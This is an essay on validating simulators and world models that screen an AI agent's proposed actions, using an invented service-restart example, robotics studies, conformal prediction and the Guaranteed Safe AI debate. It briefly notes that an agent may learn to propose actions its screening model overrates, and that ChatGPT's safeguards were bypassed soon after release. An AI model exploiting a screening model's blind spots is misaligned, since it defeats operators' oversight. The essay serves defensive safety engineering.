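Suppose the agent chooses what share of traffic to move to a second data centre. The benefit rises steadily from 0 to 1 as the share goes from 0 to 99 per cent, then drops to 0 at 100 per cent because the second centre fails if it receives all the traffic. The experts assume that the benefit is proportional to the share, and they fit the slope to unlimited data in which the share was random.

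The fitted slope is 0.995, and the mean squared error is only about 0.003. But the line is highest at 100 per cent, so the agent moves all the traffic. The model predicts a benefit of 0.995, but the real benefit is zero. The data were unlimited and randomised, so neither a longer log nor an experiment of the same kind would change the fitted line. The experts would have to question the assumption that the relationship is a straight line, or test the action the model recommends.

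Bastani and colleagues give a general formula for the bias. If a policy π chooses action π(x) in state x, the model overstates its value by

E[Q̂(x, π(x)) − Q*(x, π(x))],

where Q̂ is the predicted outcome and Q* the true average. This is the model's average error on the actions the policy chooses. An accuracy test on a log averages the error over the actions people took, which can be a very different set.

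To see how large the bias could be, Bastani and colleagues simulated a programme that assigns refugees to cities, in which no assignment could raise expected employment above what random assignment achieves. The usual method fits a model, uses it to choose assignments, and then uses a fitted model again to estimate the gain. In the simulation, this method estimated gains of around 60 per cent. Studies of real refugee data had reported gains of 22 to 75 per cent using similar methods. Those gains may still be real. After Bastani and colleagues shared their criticism, one of the teams behind those studies developed estimates that don't rely on a predictive model, to establish the gains more rigorously.

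Researchers often use a model to estimate how much a model-based decision improves results. Bastani and colleagues found 55 papers in the journal *Management Science* that estimated a model, optimised a decision with it and reported the improvement. Of these, 53 also used a model to estimate the improvement, and 35 used the same model for both steps. Developers of a screening step would make the equivalent mistake if they reported that an agent's approved actions succeed 73 per cent of the time based only on the simulator's prediction.

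### Testing a planner where the truth is known

In *Outcome-Aware Agents*, Madapathi measured both forecast error and bad choices on the same systems, which few studies do. The systems were synthetic, so Madapathi could compute the effect each candidate action would have had. Five systems had 10 variables and two had 20, all with random causal graphs. The training data covered 10,000 time steps, and in about half of them a randomly chosen variable was set to a random value.

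The test used the planner from the first section, which simulates each candidate action, discards those that look unsafe and picks the best of the rest. It had six candidates in each of 300 test episodes per system. An action was unsafe if it pushed a particular variable over a threshold within three steps. Madapathi used the variable with the most direct and indirect causes, so the planner had to trace effects through the graph. A quarter of the episodes had no safe candidate, and the right response in those was to defer.

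Some systems are harder than others, so Madapathi put the rate of unsafe choices on the scale introduced in the first section:

normalised excess violations = (v − v_oracle) / (v_no-model − v_oracle).

Here v is the planner's rate, v_oracle is its rate with the true equations, and v_no-model is its rate when it assumes that actions change nothing. In one system, these rates were 17, 10 and 32 per cent, so the ratio is (17 − 10)/(32 − 10), or about 0.32.

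Madapathi compared the structured model, a structural causal model that learned its graph and functions from the data, with three unstructured neural networks. The table gives the average normalised excess violations, where lower is safer.

| System and action | Structured model | Best unstructured model | Structured model given the true graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 variables, action sets one | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
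| 10 variables, action sets two | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| 20 variables, action sets one | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| 20 variables, action sets two | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.36 |

The structured model had the lower forecast error in all 396 paired comparisons. But in the first row, it was safer than its best competitor in only 8 of 15 paired runs, so the difference between 0.25 and 0.31 is within the noise. For actions that set two variables at once, which never occurred in training, the structured model was safer in at least 13 of 15 runs. The results for 20 variables come from only two systems.

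Other results also show that a more accurate model can be less safe, and that a model can become safer without becoming more accurate. On the 10-variable systems, one unstructured model had about half the forecast error of another (0.011 against 0.023) but slightly more excess violations (0.38 against 0.36). On the 20-variable systems, extra training data about alternative actions left the structured model's error unchanged at 0.032 but reduced its excess violations from 0.41 to 0.33. Accuracy still matters, because the more accurate models were mostly safer.

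A low one-step error also doesn't guarantee good actions. A version of the structured model that learned its own internal coordinates had a one-step error of 0.033, close to the 0.030 of the version that used the observed variables, but its excess violations were 0.68 compared with 0.25. The large difference in forecasting appeared only over three steps, which is how far ahead the planner looked. A validation test should therefore cover the same time span as the forecasts used for screening.

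### How a 36-fold improvement disappeared

In the first version of the study, Madapathi reported that the causal model made unsafe choices in 0.5 per cent of cases, compared with 18 per cent for a Transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. Madapathi later withdrew the claim of a 36-fold improvement after finding two faults.

The causal model had not learned any causal structure. Its graph was empty and the true graph had eight arrows, so the two differed by eight arrows. The first version had described that difference as a sign of precise learning.

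Passing the test didn't require learning causal structure either. Every candidate action directly set the variable that determined safety or the one that determined success. A model could pass by predicting that a variable set to 2 would equal 2, even if it had learned nothing about the rest of the system. The unsafe values were also larger than any in the training data, and the Transformer had trouble extrapolating to them. When Madapathi moved them inside the training range, its rate of unsafe choices fell from 15.6 to 2.0 per cent.

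Testing a model with an empty graph would have made both faults easy to find. If that model does as well as the real one, the test can't be measuring the graph. For the invented service, the operators could compare their simulator with a rule that always predicts each action's overall recovery rate. Their test should also include actions that work only through several steps, such as blocking repeat requests.

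The revised study is much more careful, but it has limits beyond the small, favourable test systems noted in the first section. It has a single author, includes no language models, and uses a planner that ignores the uncertainty in its forecasts. We therefore can't use its numbers to judge how safe a hand-built simulator of a real service would be. Its testing method is more useful, but operators would need to use real outcomes in place of the true equations, which nobody has for a real service.

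### Do simulators rank robots correctly?

Robotics researchers do have real outcomes, because they run the same policies (robot control programs) in a simulator and on a physical robot and compare the success rates. Many report the Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the two sets of success rates follow a straight line. *SimFoundry* (2026) explains that this does not directly measure whether the simulator ranks policies correctly, and adds the *mean maximum rank violation*. To calculate it, researchers take each policy, find the others that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it, and record the largest difference in real performance between that policy and any of them. They then average these differences over all the policies.

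The two simulators at the start of this section show why both measures are useful. Simulator A picks the wrong action even though its forecasts have a Pearson correlation of 0.96 with the true values. Its mean maximum rank violation is (0.05 + 0.05 + 0)/3, or about 0.03. Simulator B has a perfect correlation and no rank violations, but all its forecasts are 15 points too low. Neither measure detects this error, so *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), on a simulator for surgical robots, also reports the average difference between simulated and real success rates.

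Teams that present a new simulator tend to report high agreement between simulated and real results. *RoboWorld* (2026) compares a learned simulator with a leaderboard of real robot trials and finds a Pearson correlation of 0.989 and a rank correlation of 0.970 across eight policies. *WorldComposer* (2026) reports a Pearson correlation of 0.91 for four policies on three tasks. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) could compare simulated and real results for only one task and three policies. Two of the policies succeeded in both settings, and the third failed in both.

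Some simulators rank policies correctly but misestimate their success rates. In *DREAM* (2026), simulated success rates were 7 to 14 percentage points below real ones, with one exception, but the policies still ranked in the same order. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) reports strong correlations between simulated and real scores on four tasks, with the simulated scores slightly too high. Such simulators may be good enough for choosing between two policies whose performance differs clearly, but using them to decide whether a policy meets a required success rate would be risky.

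*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares three existing simulators, and its results are less favorable. The researchers tested five policies that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. They ran 11,800 simulated and 1,115 real trials across nine tabletop tasks, varying the scene's appearance and layout, the wording of the instructions and the objects. The last column of the table is calculated from the paper's published rankings.

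| Simulator | Mean rank correlation | Range across types of variation | Best real policy ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIMPLER | 0.40 | 0.2 to 0.7 | 2 of 3 types |
| VLA-Arena | 0.575 | 0.0 to 1.0 | 3 of 4 types |
| REALM | 0.70 | 0.6 to 0.9 | 3 of 4 types |

VLA-Arena ranked the policies in exactly the right order when the instructions changed. When the appearance of the scene changed, it ranked the policy that performed best in reality fourth and the one that performed worst second. Its average correlation was lower than REALM's, but it identified the best policy as often. A developer would therefore have done equally well with either one when choosing the best policy, but not when discarding the worst two.

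These correlations are rough. With five policies, a random order would reach a rank correlation of 0.7 or higher about one time in nine. The ranking from real trials is also uncertain, because the researchers ran only five for each combination of policy, task and type of variation.

In the same study, unfamiliar objects hurt the policies' performance most on the real robot, followed by changes in layout. REALM reproduced this pattern, but in VLA-Arena layout changes hurt performance more than unfamiliar objects did. The operators of the invented service could similarly check whether restarts fail under the same conditions in the simulator as in reality.

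Training the policies briefly in REALM before the test raised the simulator's mean rank correlation from 0.70 to 0.875. Ten demonstrations per task worked best. With twenty, the policies' pattern of weaknesses in the simulator matched reality less well than with no extra training, probably because the policies had adapted to quirks of the simulator. This is limited but direct evidence that training an agent in a simulator can make the simulator's evaluations of that agent less accurate.

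Even a high correlation across policies is only indirect evidence of how well a model screens actions. A policy's success rate averages over many starting positions, so errors in individual cases can cancel out, but screening compares actions from a single starting state, without that averaging. Policies that range from very poor to very good are also easier to rank than an agent's best few proposals, which may be nearly equal.

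### What a decision-focused test should measure

The operators should test the scoring model on actions the agent proposes, in the states where it proposes them, and after any search or training against the score. They need several measures, which require different outcomes:

| Measure | Definition | Real outcomes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Overestimate | Average score of the chosen actions minus their average outcome | Those of the chosen actions |
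| Unsafe acceptances | Share of accepted actions that lead to an unsafe outcome | Those of the accepted actions |
| Needless rejections | Share of rejected actions that would have been safe | Those of a random sample of rejected actions, where trying them is acceptable |
| Regret | True value of the best candidate minus that of the chosen one | Those of actions that software picks at random from the leading candidates |

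Simulator A would score higher than simulator B on the validation metrics that compare whole distributions. Such metrics are still useful for finding which part of a simulator to repair, but they don't replace these measures. The operators should also compare the agent's results with those of a simple rule, such as always restarting. If following the scores does no better than the rule, the simulator isn't improving the choice of action.

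An overestimate can be detected from relatively few outcomes. If the chosen actions score 0.73 on average but only 60 per cent of them succeed, about 100 outcomes will usually be enough. It is much harder to detect that simulator A ranks two actions in the wrong order. If their true success rates differ by 5 percentage points, the operators would need about 1,500 randomised incidents per action for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. They may reasonably decide not to run that test, since choosing the worse action lowers the chance of success by only 5 percentage points per incident.

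A few hundred safe outcomes are too few to rule out rare disasters. If 300 accepted actions in a row cause no unsafe outcome, we can be 95 per cent confident only that the rate of unsafe outcomes is below about 1 per cent. An agent that takes 1,000 actions a day could still cause up to about ten unsafe outcomes daily, on average.

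## When should a score be set aside, and when must the model be checked again?

Test results apply to the actions and states tested, but a simulator will usually score others too. Operators therefore need a record of what the tests covered and a rule for handling proposals outside that coverage.

### Recording where a model has been tested

NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) defines the domain of validation as the set of inputs for which a program's results agree acceptably with reality. The program can also produce results for inputs outside this domain. Before each use, someone compares the proposed use with the uses the developers have approved. If it falls outside the approved uses or the domain of validation, the results must carry a warning that states which limit the user exceeded, by how much, and how this may affect the results.

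A human reader can act on such a warning, but it has no effect on software that only compares a score with a threshold. The screening step should therefore check whether the proposal is within the domain before using the score, and defer if it isn't.

NASA began work on its modeling standard after the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003. *NASA Standard for Models and Simulations*, by Blattnig, Luckring and colleagues, describes how engineers used a program called Crater to estimate the damage from foam that had hit the shuttle. The foam was 400 times larger than anything in the program's validated range. Crater predicted a hole deeper than the protective tiles, but the engineers assumed that the foam had not broken through, because the program had overestimated damage in tests with small projectiles and did not account for a denser layer at the bottom of the tiles. The hole that destroyed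 Columbia was in the leading edge of a wing, not in the tiles, so the accident doesn't show that Crater's prediction was right. The engineers' reasoning was still weak, because a program that overestimates the damage from small projectiles may underestimate it for something 400 times larger.

For the invented restart simulator, the record might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Action | One restart of the whole service |
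| Tested states | 200 to 900 requests a second, up to 20,000 requests waiting, database responding |
| Outcome | Whether the service is healthy after an hour |
| Evidence | 100 randomised restarts, scored by version 4 of the simulator |
| Not tested | A second restart within the hour, or any restart while the database is down |

Software can easily catch an action type that is not on the list, such as moving traffic to another data centre with a tool the agent has only just received, or a single value that is out of range, such as 40,000 waiting requests. Untested combinations are harder to catch, because traffic of 850 requests a second and a queue of 19,000 may each be within range even if no tested incident had both. Tests can't cover every combination, since ten yes-or-no facts about an incident already give 1,024.

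The screening step can instead count the tested restarts that resemble the present incident, and defer if there are fewer than, say, 20. The experts must decide which facts to compare, and the check will miss any relevant fact they leave out. Combinations of actions also need their own tests, because a restart and an update rollback may each work alone but interfere with each other if the agent does both at once.

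A model's domain doesn't automatically include the conditions used to calibrate it. *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning* (2025) advises developers to record separately the conditions for calibration, validation and the intended forecasts. In its ice-sheet example, the calibration data are one glacier's surface speeds in a steady state, the validation data are changes over the last decade, and the forecast is for 2100.

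The edge of the domain can also depend on the decision. *Decision Oriented Technique (DOTechnique)* (2025) counts a simple model as valid wherever it leads to the same decision as a more detailed one. In its traffic example, a model that assumes constant acceleration is valid only when other cars are far enough away. The method finds the edge by binary search, which halves the remaining range at each step. If the operators used a test copy of the invented service as the detailed model, they could test five queue lengths between zero and 32,000 requests and locate the edge to within 1,000. But this search is reliable only if there is a single edge, so it could miss a separate error at short queues.

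### How much evidence puts a region inside the domain?

An ordinary statistical test makes it too easy to include a region with little data. Suppose the simulator forecasts a 75 per cent recovery rate, and 15 of 25 restarts succeed. The 95 per cent confidence interval is about 41 to 79 per cent, so the test doesn't reject the forecast, even if the true rate is 60 per cent.

An *equivalence test* treats a model's error as too large unless the data show that it is small. *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design* (2026) uses one to compare factory models written by language-model agents with reference models. For throughput, the 90 per cent confidence interval for the relative difference must lie within plus or minus 5 per cent.

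The operators of the invented service might allow an error of 10 percentage points. If the simulator forecasts that 60 per cent of restarts will succeed and 60 of 100 do, the 90 per cent interval extends about 8 points either way, so the region enters the domain. If 15 of 25 succeed, the interval extends 16 points either way, and the region stays out until there are more data. *Statistical Validation of Computer Models* (2026) tests a simulator over its whole range of inputs and then over parts of it, to show where the simulator needs improvement. It also notes that whether a detected discrepancy matters depends on its size and the accuracy the application needs.

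### Deciding from an interval

Suppose the operators permit a restart only if it has at least a 0.5 chance of leading to recovery. If the forecast is an interval instead of a single number, the screening step accepts the restart when the whole interval is at or above 0.5, rejects it when the whole interval is below 0.5, and otherwise defers.

The bounds from the engineers' log, 0.42 to 0.82, allow for any hidden confounding, but they lie on both sides of 0.5. The screening step therefore defers. Now suppose the operators restart the service in 100 randomly chosen incidents and it recovers in 60. The usual 95 per cent interval is

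0.60 ± 1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 / 100),

or about 0.504 to 0.696, which narrowly permits the restart.

With 59 recoveries, the lower end would have been 0.494, and the screening step would have deferred. The decision also depends on the formula. For the actual count, the Wilson interval, which suits small samples better, starts at 0.502, but the more cautious "exact" interval starts at 0.497. The operators should therefore choose the formula before they see the results.

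The permission also applies only to the average incident. If 50 of the 100 faults were severe and 20 of those cleared up, the interval for severe faults is 0.26 to 0.54. A screening step that can detect severe faults should use this interval for them and defer.

### What deferring costs

*Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) suggests measuring unnecessary deferrals as well as unsafe acceptances. A self-driving car that keeps waiting to turn left avoids an immediate collision, but it may cause a deadlock or make other drivers less predictable. The service in the invented example also stays down while the agent waits for an answer.

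A fixed minimum of 0.5 doesn't account for the time each choice can waste. Suppose a failed restart prolongs the outage by an hour, while an engineer takes 20 minutes to respond but can then tell whether a restart will work. If p is the chance that a restart works, restarting immediately wastes (1 − p) × 60 minutes on average, and asking wastes 20. These are equal when p is about 0.67. At 0.60, restarting wastes 24 minutes on average, so asking is slightly better.

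At night, the engineer takes 40 minutes, and the break-even chance falls to 0.33. The log's lower bound of 0.42 is then enough to justify an immediate restart, because restarting wastes at most 35 minutes on average, or about 37 with the margin for chance, which is less than the engineer's 40. The same interval can therefore lead to deferral or acceptance, depending on how long the engineer takes. This calculation suits only actions whose failure does limited harm.

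Asking the engineer is useful only if the engineer has information that the simulator lacks. Otherwise, it may be better for the agent to collect more information, which Ma and colleagues list as a separate option from deferring. For example, the agent could read the error messages to find out how severe the fault is. Frequent deferrals can also defeat their purpose, because an engineer who receives thirty requests a night may start approving them without reading them.

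### Turning past errors into intervals

The intervals so far describe a success rate over many incidents. Operators may also want one for a single outcome, such as how long the next recovery will take. *Conformal prediction* builds such an interval from a model's past errors. *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift* (2026) sets out the method, which works as follows for recovery times:

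1. Take n restarts that nobody used to build or calibrate the simulator, and compute the size of each forecast error, s_i = |y_i − ŷ_i|.
2. Choose α, the share of future intervals that may miss the true outcome, such as 0.10.
3. Find τ, the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest error, where the brackets mean rounding up.
4. For the next restart, forecast ŷ ± τ.

With 99 past restarts, τ is the 90th smallest error. If τ is 12 minutes and the simulator forecasts 25, the interval is 13 to 37 minutes. With fewer than nine restarts, τ would have to be larger than any observed error, so the method gives no finite interval.

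The method assumes that the old and new cases are *exchangeable*, meaning that shuffling their order would not change their joint distribution. The next error is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking, which gives

1 − α ≤ P(the interval contains the outcome) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

The upper limit also assumes that no two errors are equal.

The guarantee doesn't require the simulator to be accurate, but a poor simulator will have wide intervals. *Reliability of Probabilistic Emulation of Physical Systems* (2026) applied the method to long forecasts of physical systems. Between 87 and 96 per cent of outcomes fell inside the intervals, however many calibration runs it used, and adding runs mainly changed the intervals' width.

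The guarantee also holds only on average. If three-quarters of restarts follow mild faults, the intervals could contain 97 per cent of recovery times after mild faults but only 69 per cent after severe ones, and still reach 90 per cent overall.

The screening step compares the chance of recovery within an hour with its minimum, but an interval for recovery time also doesn't directly give that chance. *SteelAgent* (2026), a system that predicts the properties of steel, makes a similar conversion from an interval to a probability by assuming that errors are roughly normal and centred on zero. It notes that calibrating the intervals does not show that this assumption holds.

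### When new cases differ from old ones

*SteelAgent* shows that the intervals can fail badly when the cases are not exchangeable. Its intervals for tensile strength should have contained 90 per cent of the true values.

| Steels held back for the test | True values inside the interval | Average width (megapascals) |
|---|---|---|
| A random sample | 91.0% | 378 |
| Whole groups of grades | 83.1% | 357 |
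| Whole families | 76.1% | 385 |
| Whole data sources | 37.6% | 412 |

For steels from a new data source, nearly two-thirds of the true values fell outside the intervals. The intervals were only 9 per cent wider than in the random test, so an operator could not have recognised the problem from their width.

An agent can break exchangeability even if the service never changes. If engineers chose the calibration restarts, these may differ from the ones an agent proposes. The agent may then learn to propose actions that the simulator overrates, as the previous section described. The intervals can also change the agent's behaviour. If the screening step requires the whole interval to be under an hour, the agent may switch to types of restart that pass this rule, and their errors may be larger than those in the calibration data. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems*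 (2026) warns of this loop, in which new safety margins change the control policy and therefore the distribution of future errors.

If the cases differ only in recorded facts, analysts can reweight the past errors. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) gives the weight as

w(x) = (frequency of x among new cases) / (frequency of x among calibration cases).

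If severe faults are three times as common among the agent's restarts as among the engineers', errors on severe faults get three times the weight. *PERRY* (2025) uses such weights to evaluate a new policy with data from a different policy. The guarantee holds again if the weights are correct and outcomes depend on the recorded facts in the same way as before. Weighting cannot correct for severity if nobody recorded it.

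*Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) describes giving recent errors more weight to handle gradual change. *A Unified Mamba--MoE Surrogate for Closed-Loop Simulation and Measurement-Window Forecasting* (2026) adjusts its interval widths during use to keep the miss rate near the target. It describes the resulting coverage as empirical, not guaranteed, because its errors come from overlapping stretches of time. This kind of adjustment also comes too late for the agent actions that revealed the problem.

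### Comparing forecasts with outcomes during use

To monitor a simulator, operators need to store each forecast and its interval before the action runs, along with the starting state, the verdict, and the simulator and agent versions. They add the outcome later. If an engineer steps in before the hour is up, the log should record this, because the forecast covered only the restart. Vyas and colleagues recommend keeping a similar record of every proposal in industrial plants and call it non-negotiable.

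The operators should also decide in advance what will count as *drift*, a lasting change in the simulator's errors. A weekly test at the 5 per cent level would raise two or three false alarms a year. A *cumulative sum test* uses a running total instead. Suppose accepted restarts normally succeed 60 per cent of the time, as forecast, and the operators want to detect a fall to 40 per cent. Starting from zero, they add 1 for each failure and subtract 1 for each success, but never let the total go below zero. They raise an alarm when it reaches 10.

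If the success rate stays at 60 per cent, this test raises a false alarm about once in 800 restarts. If the rate falls to 40 per cent, the alarm comes after about 40 restarts on average, and if it falls only to 50 per cent, after about 110. A lower alarm level would detect changes sooner but raise more false alarms. If forecasts differ between incidents, the operators can, for each incident, take the forecast probability, subtract the outcome (1 or 0) and a small allowance, then add up the results and set the alarm level by simulation.

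This test detects forecasts that have become too optimistic. Detecting ones that have become too pessimistic requires a second total that counts in the other direction, and outcomes from a sample of rejected actions. An alarm doesn't identify the cause. For example, restarts may fail more often because the service has changed, the agent proposes them in harder cases, or more faults are severe.

### Which changes call for renewed validation?

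Some changes should lead to new tests before any alarm:

| What changed | Example | What may no longer hold | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system | A new database | The simulator's functions and parameters | New outcomes for each affected action |
| The agent | A new language model, prompt, tool or round of training | The match between tested and proposed actions | Whether its proposals lie inside the domain, and how they turn out |
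| The population | New customers or different kinds of fault | Average success rates and intervals | Results for each recorded group of incidents |

NASA asks developers to state in advance which changes to the real system would make a model obsolete. The causal graph can help operators decide what to retest after a change, provided the graph is accurate. For example, a new database may change how latency responds to CPU load without changing how traffic affects CPU load, so the operators might retest only the latency function and the forecasts that depend on it.

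Changes to the agent are easier to overlook, because a provider can update a language model without notice. Vyas and colleagues recommend pinning and logging the model's version, and replaying a set of recorded faults after every update. They judge the replay by whether the validator accepts the agent's proposals, even if the wording differs. A successful replay shows that the new version can still handle those faults, but the agent may behave differently on other faults.

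The US Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued with two other agencies in April 2026, tells banks to watch for changes in products, clients and market conditions. It also says that when a model relies heavily on expert judgement, comparing forecasts with outcomes helps to evaluate that judgement. The guidance is not binding and excludes agentic AI, but its principles apply to traditional quantitative models, which hand-built simulators often resemble.

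### Repairing a model that has failed

Like calibration data, incidents that the developers used to repair a fault can't independently test the repair. Suppose the developers try 20 repairs that all leave the simulator wrong, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of passing a test by luck. The chance that at least one passes is 64 per cent.

The developers can avoid this by splitting the data before they start. They use one part to diagnose the fault and compare repairs, and test only the final version on the other. If that version fails, the next one needs new incidents. With five suitable restarts a week, collecting 100 would take 20 weeks.

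NASA requires a record of every defect from discovery to closure, and recommends recording an identifier and the reason for the change with each version. Operators should also record which incidents the developers used for each version, so that nobody later mistakes those incidents for independent evidence. They should rerun the old tests to check whether a repair has broken something else.

The Federal Reserve lists several remedies, including an *overlay* (a correction applied to the output), recalibration and redevelopment. If the invented simulator forecasts 0.70 when the true rate is 0.60, the simplest overlay subtracts 0.10. But if severe faults rise from half of all incidents to 80 per cent, the true rate falls to 0.48 while the corrected forecast stays at 0.60, because the simulator doesn't include severity. Adding it would solve this, provided somebody records it. Ma and colleagues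 point out that calibration in general can't make up for a missing variable.

Restricting the simulator's use is better when the fault affects only certain actions, operators cannot record the missing variable, or there are too few incidents to test a repair. In the earlier example, where the simulator overestimated how well a second restart would work, the operators could stop using it for second restarts and keep using it for first ones. The Federal Reserve likewise suggests limits on use or closer monitoring when a bank urgently needs a model before validation is complete.

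The developers should also test any restriction of the simulator's domain on incidents they didn't use to choose it. If they divide the incidents into ten groups and keep only those in which the simulator did well, it will have done well in some of them by chance. If most of the agent's proposals fall outside the restricted domain, the operators may do better with a short list of permitted actions than with a simulator that nearly always leads to deferral.

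## Can models of open-ended settings be validated?

Most of the equations in a simulator of a process plant or laboratory come from physics, and engineers can repeat a test until they know under which conditions the simulator works. Nobody has comparable equations for a company, a market or a computer network full of people. Researchers disagree about whether a scoring model for such a setting could be valid across a wide enough domain to be useful.

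### A world model, a specification and a verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) makes the most ambitious case for such models. It proposes that developers of powerful AI systems use three components to show that the systems are safe. A *world model* describes mathematically how a system's outputs affect the world, so a scoring model is a kind of world model. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a proof that the system meets the specification, or a bound on the probability that it doesn't, and other people can check the result.

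In the invented example, the world model would be the restart simulator. The specification might require the chance of losing a paid order to be below 1 in 10,000, and the verifier would have to prove that a proposed restart meets this requirement.

The proof holds only relative to the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that such a proof is still better than relying on tests alone, because testers can miss serious failures. They note that users found ways around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite months of evaluation.

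They sort world models by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None. Assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data |
| 1 | A trained simulator whose workings nobody can read |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of causal models, which people test by checking that it gives enough weight to particular human-made models |
| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited |
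| 4 | Models that come with a proof that they are sound simplifications of physical laws |
| 5 | None. The proof covers every possible world |

Dalrymple and colleagues place engineers' hand-written models at Level 4 or 5, and give aircraft controllers as an example. That seems too high for most hand-built simulators. The invented restart simulator fits Level 3 better, because experts can audit it but nobody has derived customers' behaviour from physics.

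They also concede that engineers may be unable to write an accurate enough model by hand when an AI system deals directly with people, the world economy or a sensitive ecosystem. For these cases, they suggest having language models write the world model as a program, or having a learning system infer from data a probability distribution over many candidate models. They expect more computation to bring the inferred distribution closer to the one the data justify. But more computation doesn't change the fact, shown in the fifth section, that a log of non-randomised actions is compatible with very different forecasts.

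### What the supporters have changed

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, has run a programme called Safeguarded AI since mid-2024 to develop this approach. In November 2025, it dropped its plan to train specialised AI systems to use the programme's tools. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains that general AI models had improved faster than expected and would probably learn the necessary skills anyway.

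Ammann, the current director, reports in *Safeguarded AI* (2026) that ARIA moved £18 million from machine learning to tools for writing and checking formal models. Ammann now thinks countries are less likely to agree in time to let powerful AI act only through such checks. The first applications are in cybersecurity, where an earlier US programme showed that formally verified software could withstand sustained attacks by testers, including on a manned helicopter. That is good evidence about software, whose rules people write themselves, but it may not apply to open-ended settings.

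Ammann suggests that in fields such as epidemiology and macroeconomics, verifiers may have to check models for consistency instead of correctness. This concession is important for scoring actions because a model of an economy can be free of contradictions and still wrongly predict what a tax cut would do.

Another proposal keeps several models and acts on the most cautious one. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, describes a method called *safe policy improvement*, which keeps every plausible model that is consistent with the data. It accepts a new policy π in place of the current policy π_0 only if

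V_M(π) ≥ V_M(π_0) for every model M in the set,

where V_M is the policy's value according to model M.

In one model consistent with the invented log of 1,000 incidents, the recovery rate is 42 per cent with a restart and 73.5 per cent without. With only that log, the method would therefore never approve a switch from leaving the service alone to restarting it. If the coin-toss experiment from the sixth section then gives the expected result, the method approves the switch, because even in the least favourable plausible model the recovery rate is about 1 percentage point higher with a restart.

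Delgrange acknowledges that existing versions of the method need extensive data and don't scale to general settings. The method also protects against an error only if at least one model in the set avoids it. If every model leaves out the same variable, their agreement is very weak evidence that they are correct.

### Missing variables

Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of symbolic rules, and that even with such rules it would be very hard to get accurate enough models and data on starting conditions. Ammann (2025), in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, quotes Dickson's example of the Perseverance mission to Mars, where the guarantee covered how the onboard software would run but not whether the lander would reach the ground safely.

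A missing variable can badly distort a forecast. In the invented service from the first section, the experts forgot that customers retry. Suppose the service clears 500 more requests a minute than normally arrive. The simulator then predicts that a queue of 24,000 will clear in 48 minutes. But if repeat requests each minute equal 2.5 per cent of the queue, they add 600 in the first minute, and the queue grows instead.

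With 10,000 requests waiting, the queue would clear in about 28 minutes instead of the predicted 20. Experts who didn't know about retries might conclude that the service clears only about 360 extra requests a minute. If they recalibrated the simulator to that rate, it would predict that a queue of 24,000 clears in a little over an hour, but a queue that long would never clear.

Ammann replies that a model can be reliable without being exact. It can be a *sound overapproximation*, which allows for everything the real system might do, and perhaps more. For example, it might predict only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. For the invented service, the experts could allow for 0 to 700 extra requests a minute from unknown sources. The verifier would then not approve the restart when 24,000 requests are waiting, even though the experts never thought of retries.

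The allowance is hard to choose. If it is too small, the proof may be wrong, and if it is large enough to cover every surprise, the verifier may never approve anything. In the comments on Ammann's reply, a sceptic calls it "risible" to claim that people can build overapproximations that are both sound and informative. Tom Dietterich, whom Ammann quotes, argues that proving safety in an open world would require perfect knowledge of one's own uncertainty, which is impossible.

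Hatfield-Dodds argues in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that some of the proposed proofs about DNA would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Ammann suggests checking only whether any of a virus's proteins could help it enter a human cell, and accepts that this would also rule out some useful gene therapies. Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the 2024 proposal, replies in the comments that a DNA synthesis machine could refuse any sequence that isn't on a list approved by a safety board. This answer is convincing for DNA synthesis machines, but it replaces the scoring model with a list of permitted actions.

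Ammann also recommends monitoring the real system and switching to a simpler backup when observations depart from the model. In the retry example, the simulator predicts a queue of 19,000 after ten minutes, but the real queue would be about 25,100, so a monitor would quickly detect the problem. The sceptic in the comments supports monitoring but says a real guarantee would make it pointless. That seems mistaken, because the guarantee depends on the model being right, which monitoring helps to check. However, monitoring can't recover orders that customers have already lost.

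Dalrymple and colleagues also reply, more generally, that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This helps reviewers, but some strategies rely on far fewer assumptions than others. A list of permitted actions, for example, usually needs fewer than a model of an economy.

### People who react to the model

A simulator of a chemical reactor doesn't change how the chemicals behave, but people may change their behaviour because of the actions a model recommends. Dalrymple and colleagues, arguing against relying on tests, give the example of an autonomous vehicle that drives a million miles safely. Human drivers might then become more aggressive around such vehicles as they get used to them. Any world model fitted to those million miles would have the same problem.

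Suppose the agent in the invented example can post a notice that asks customers not to retry. At first, repeat requests fall from 2.5 to 0.5 per cent of the queue each minute. With 24,000 requests waiting, that leaves 120 repeat requests a minute, so the queue clears. The operators confirm the effect in a randomised experiment, and the agent begins posting the notice in every incident. Customers then learn that outages last longer than the notice promises, and they start retrying again. The experiment measured the effect correctly, but the agent's later use of the notice changed it.

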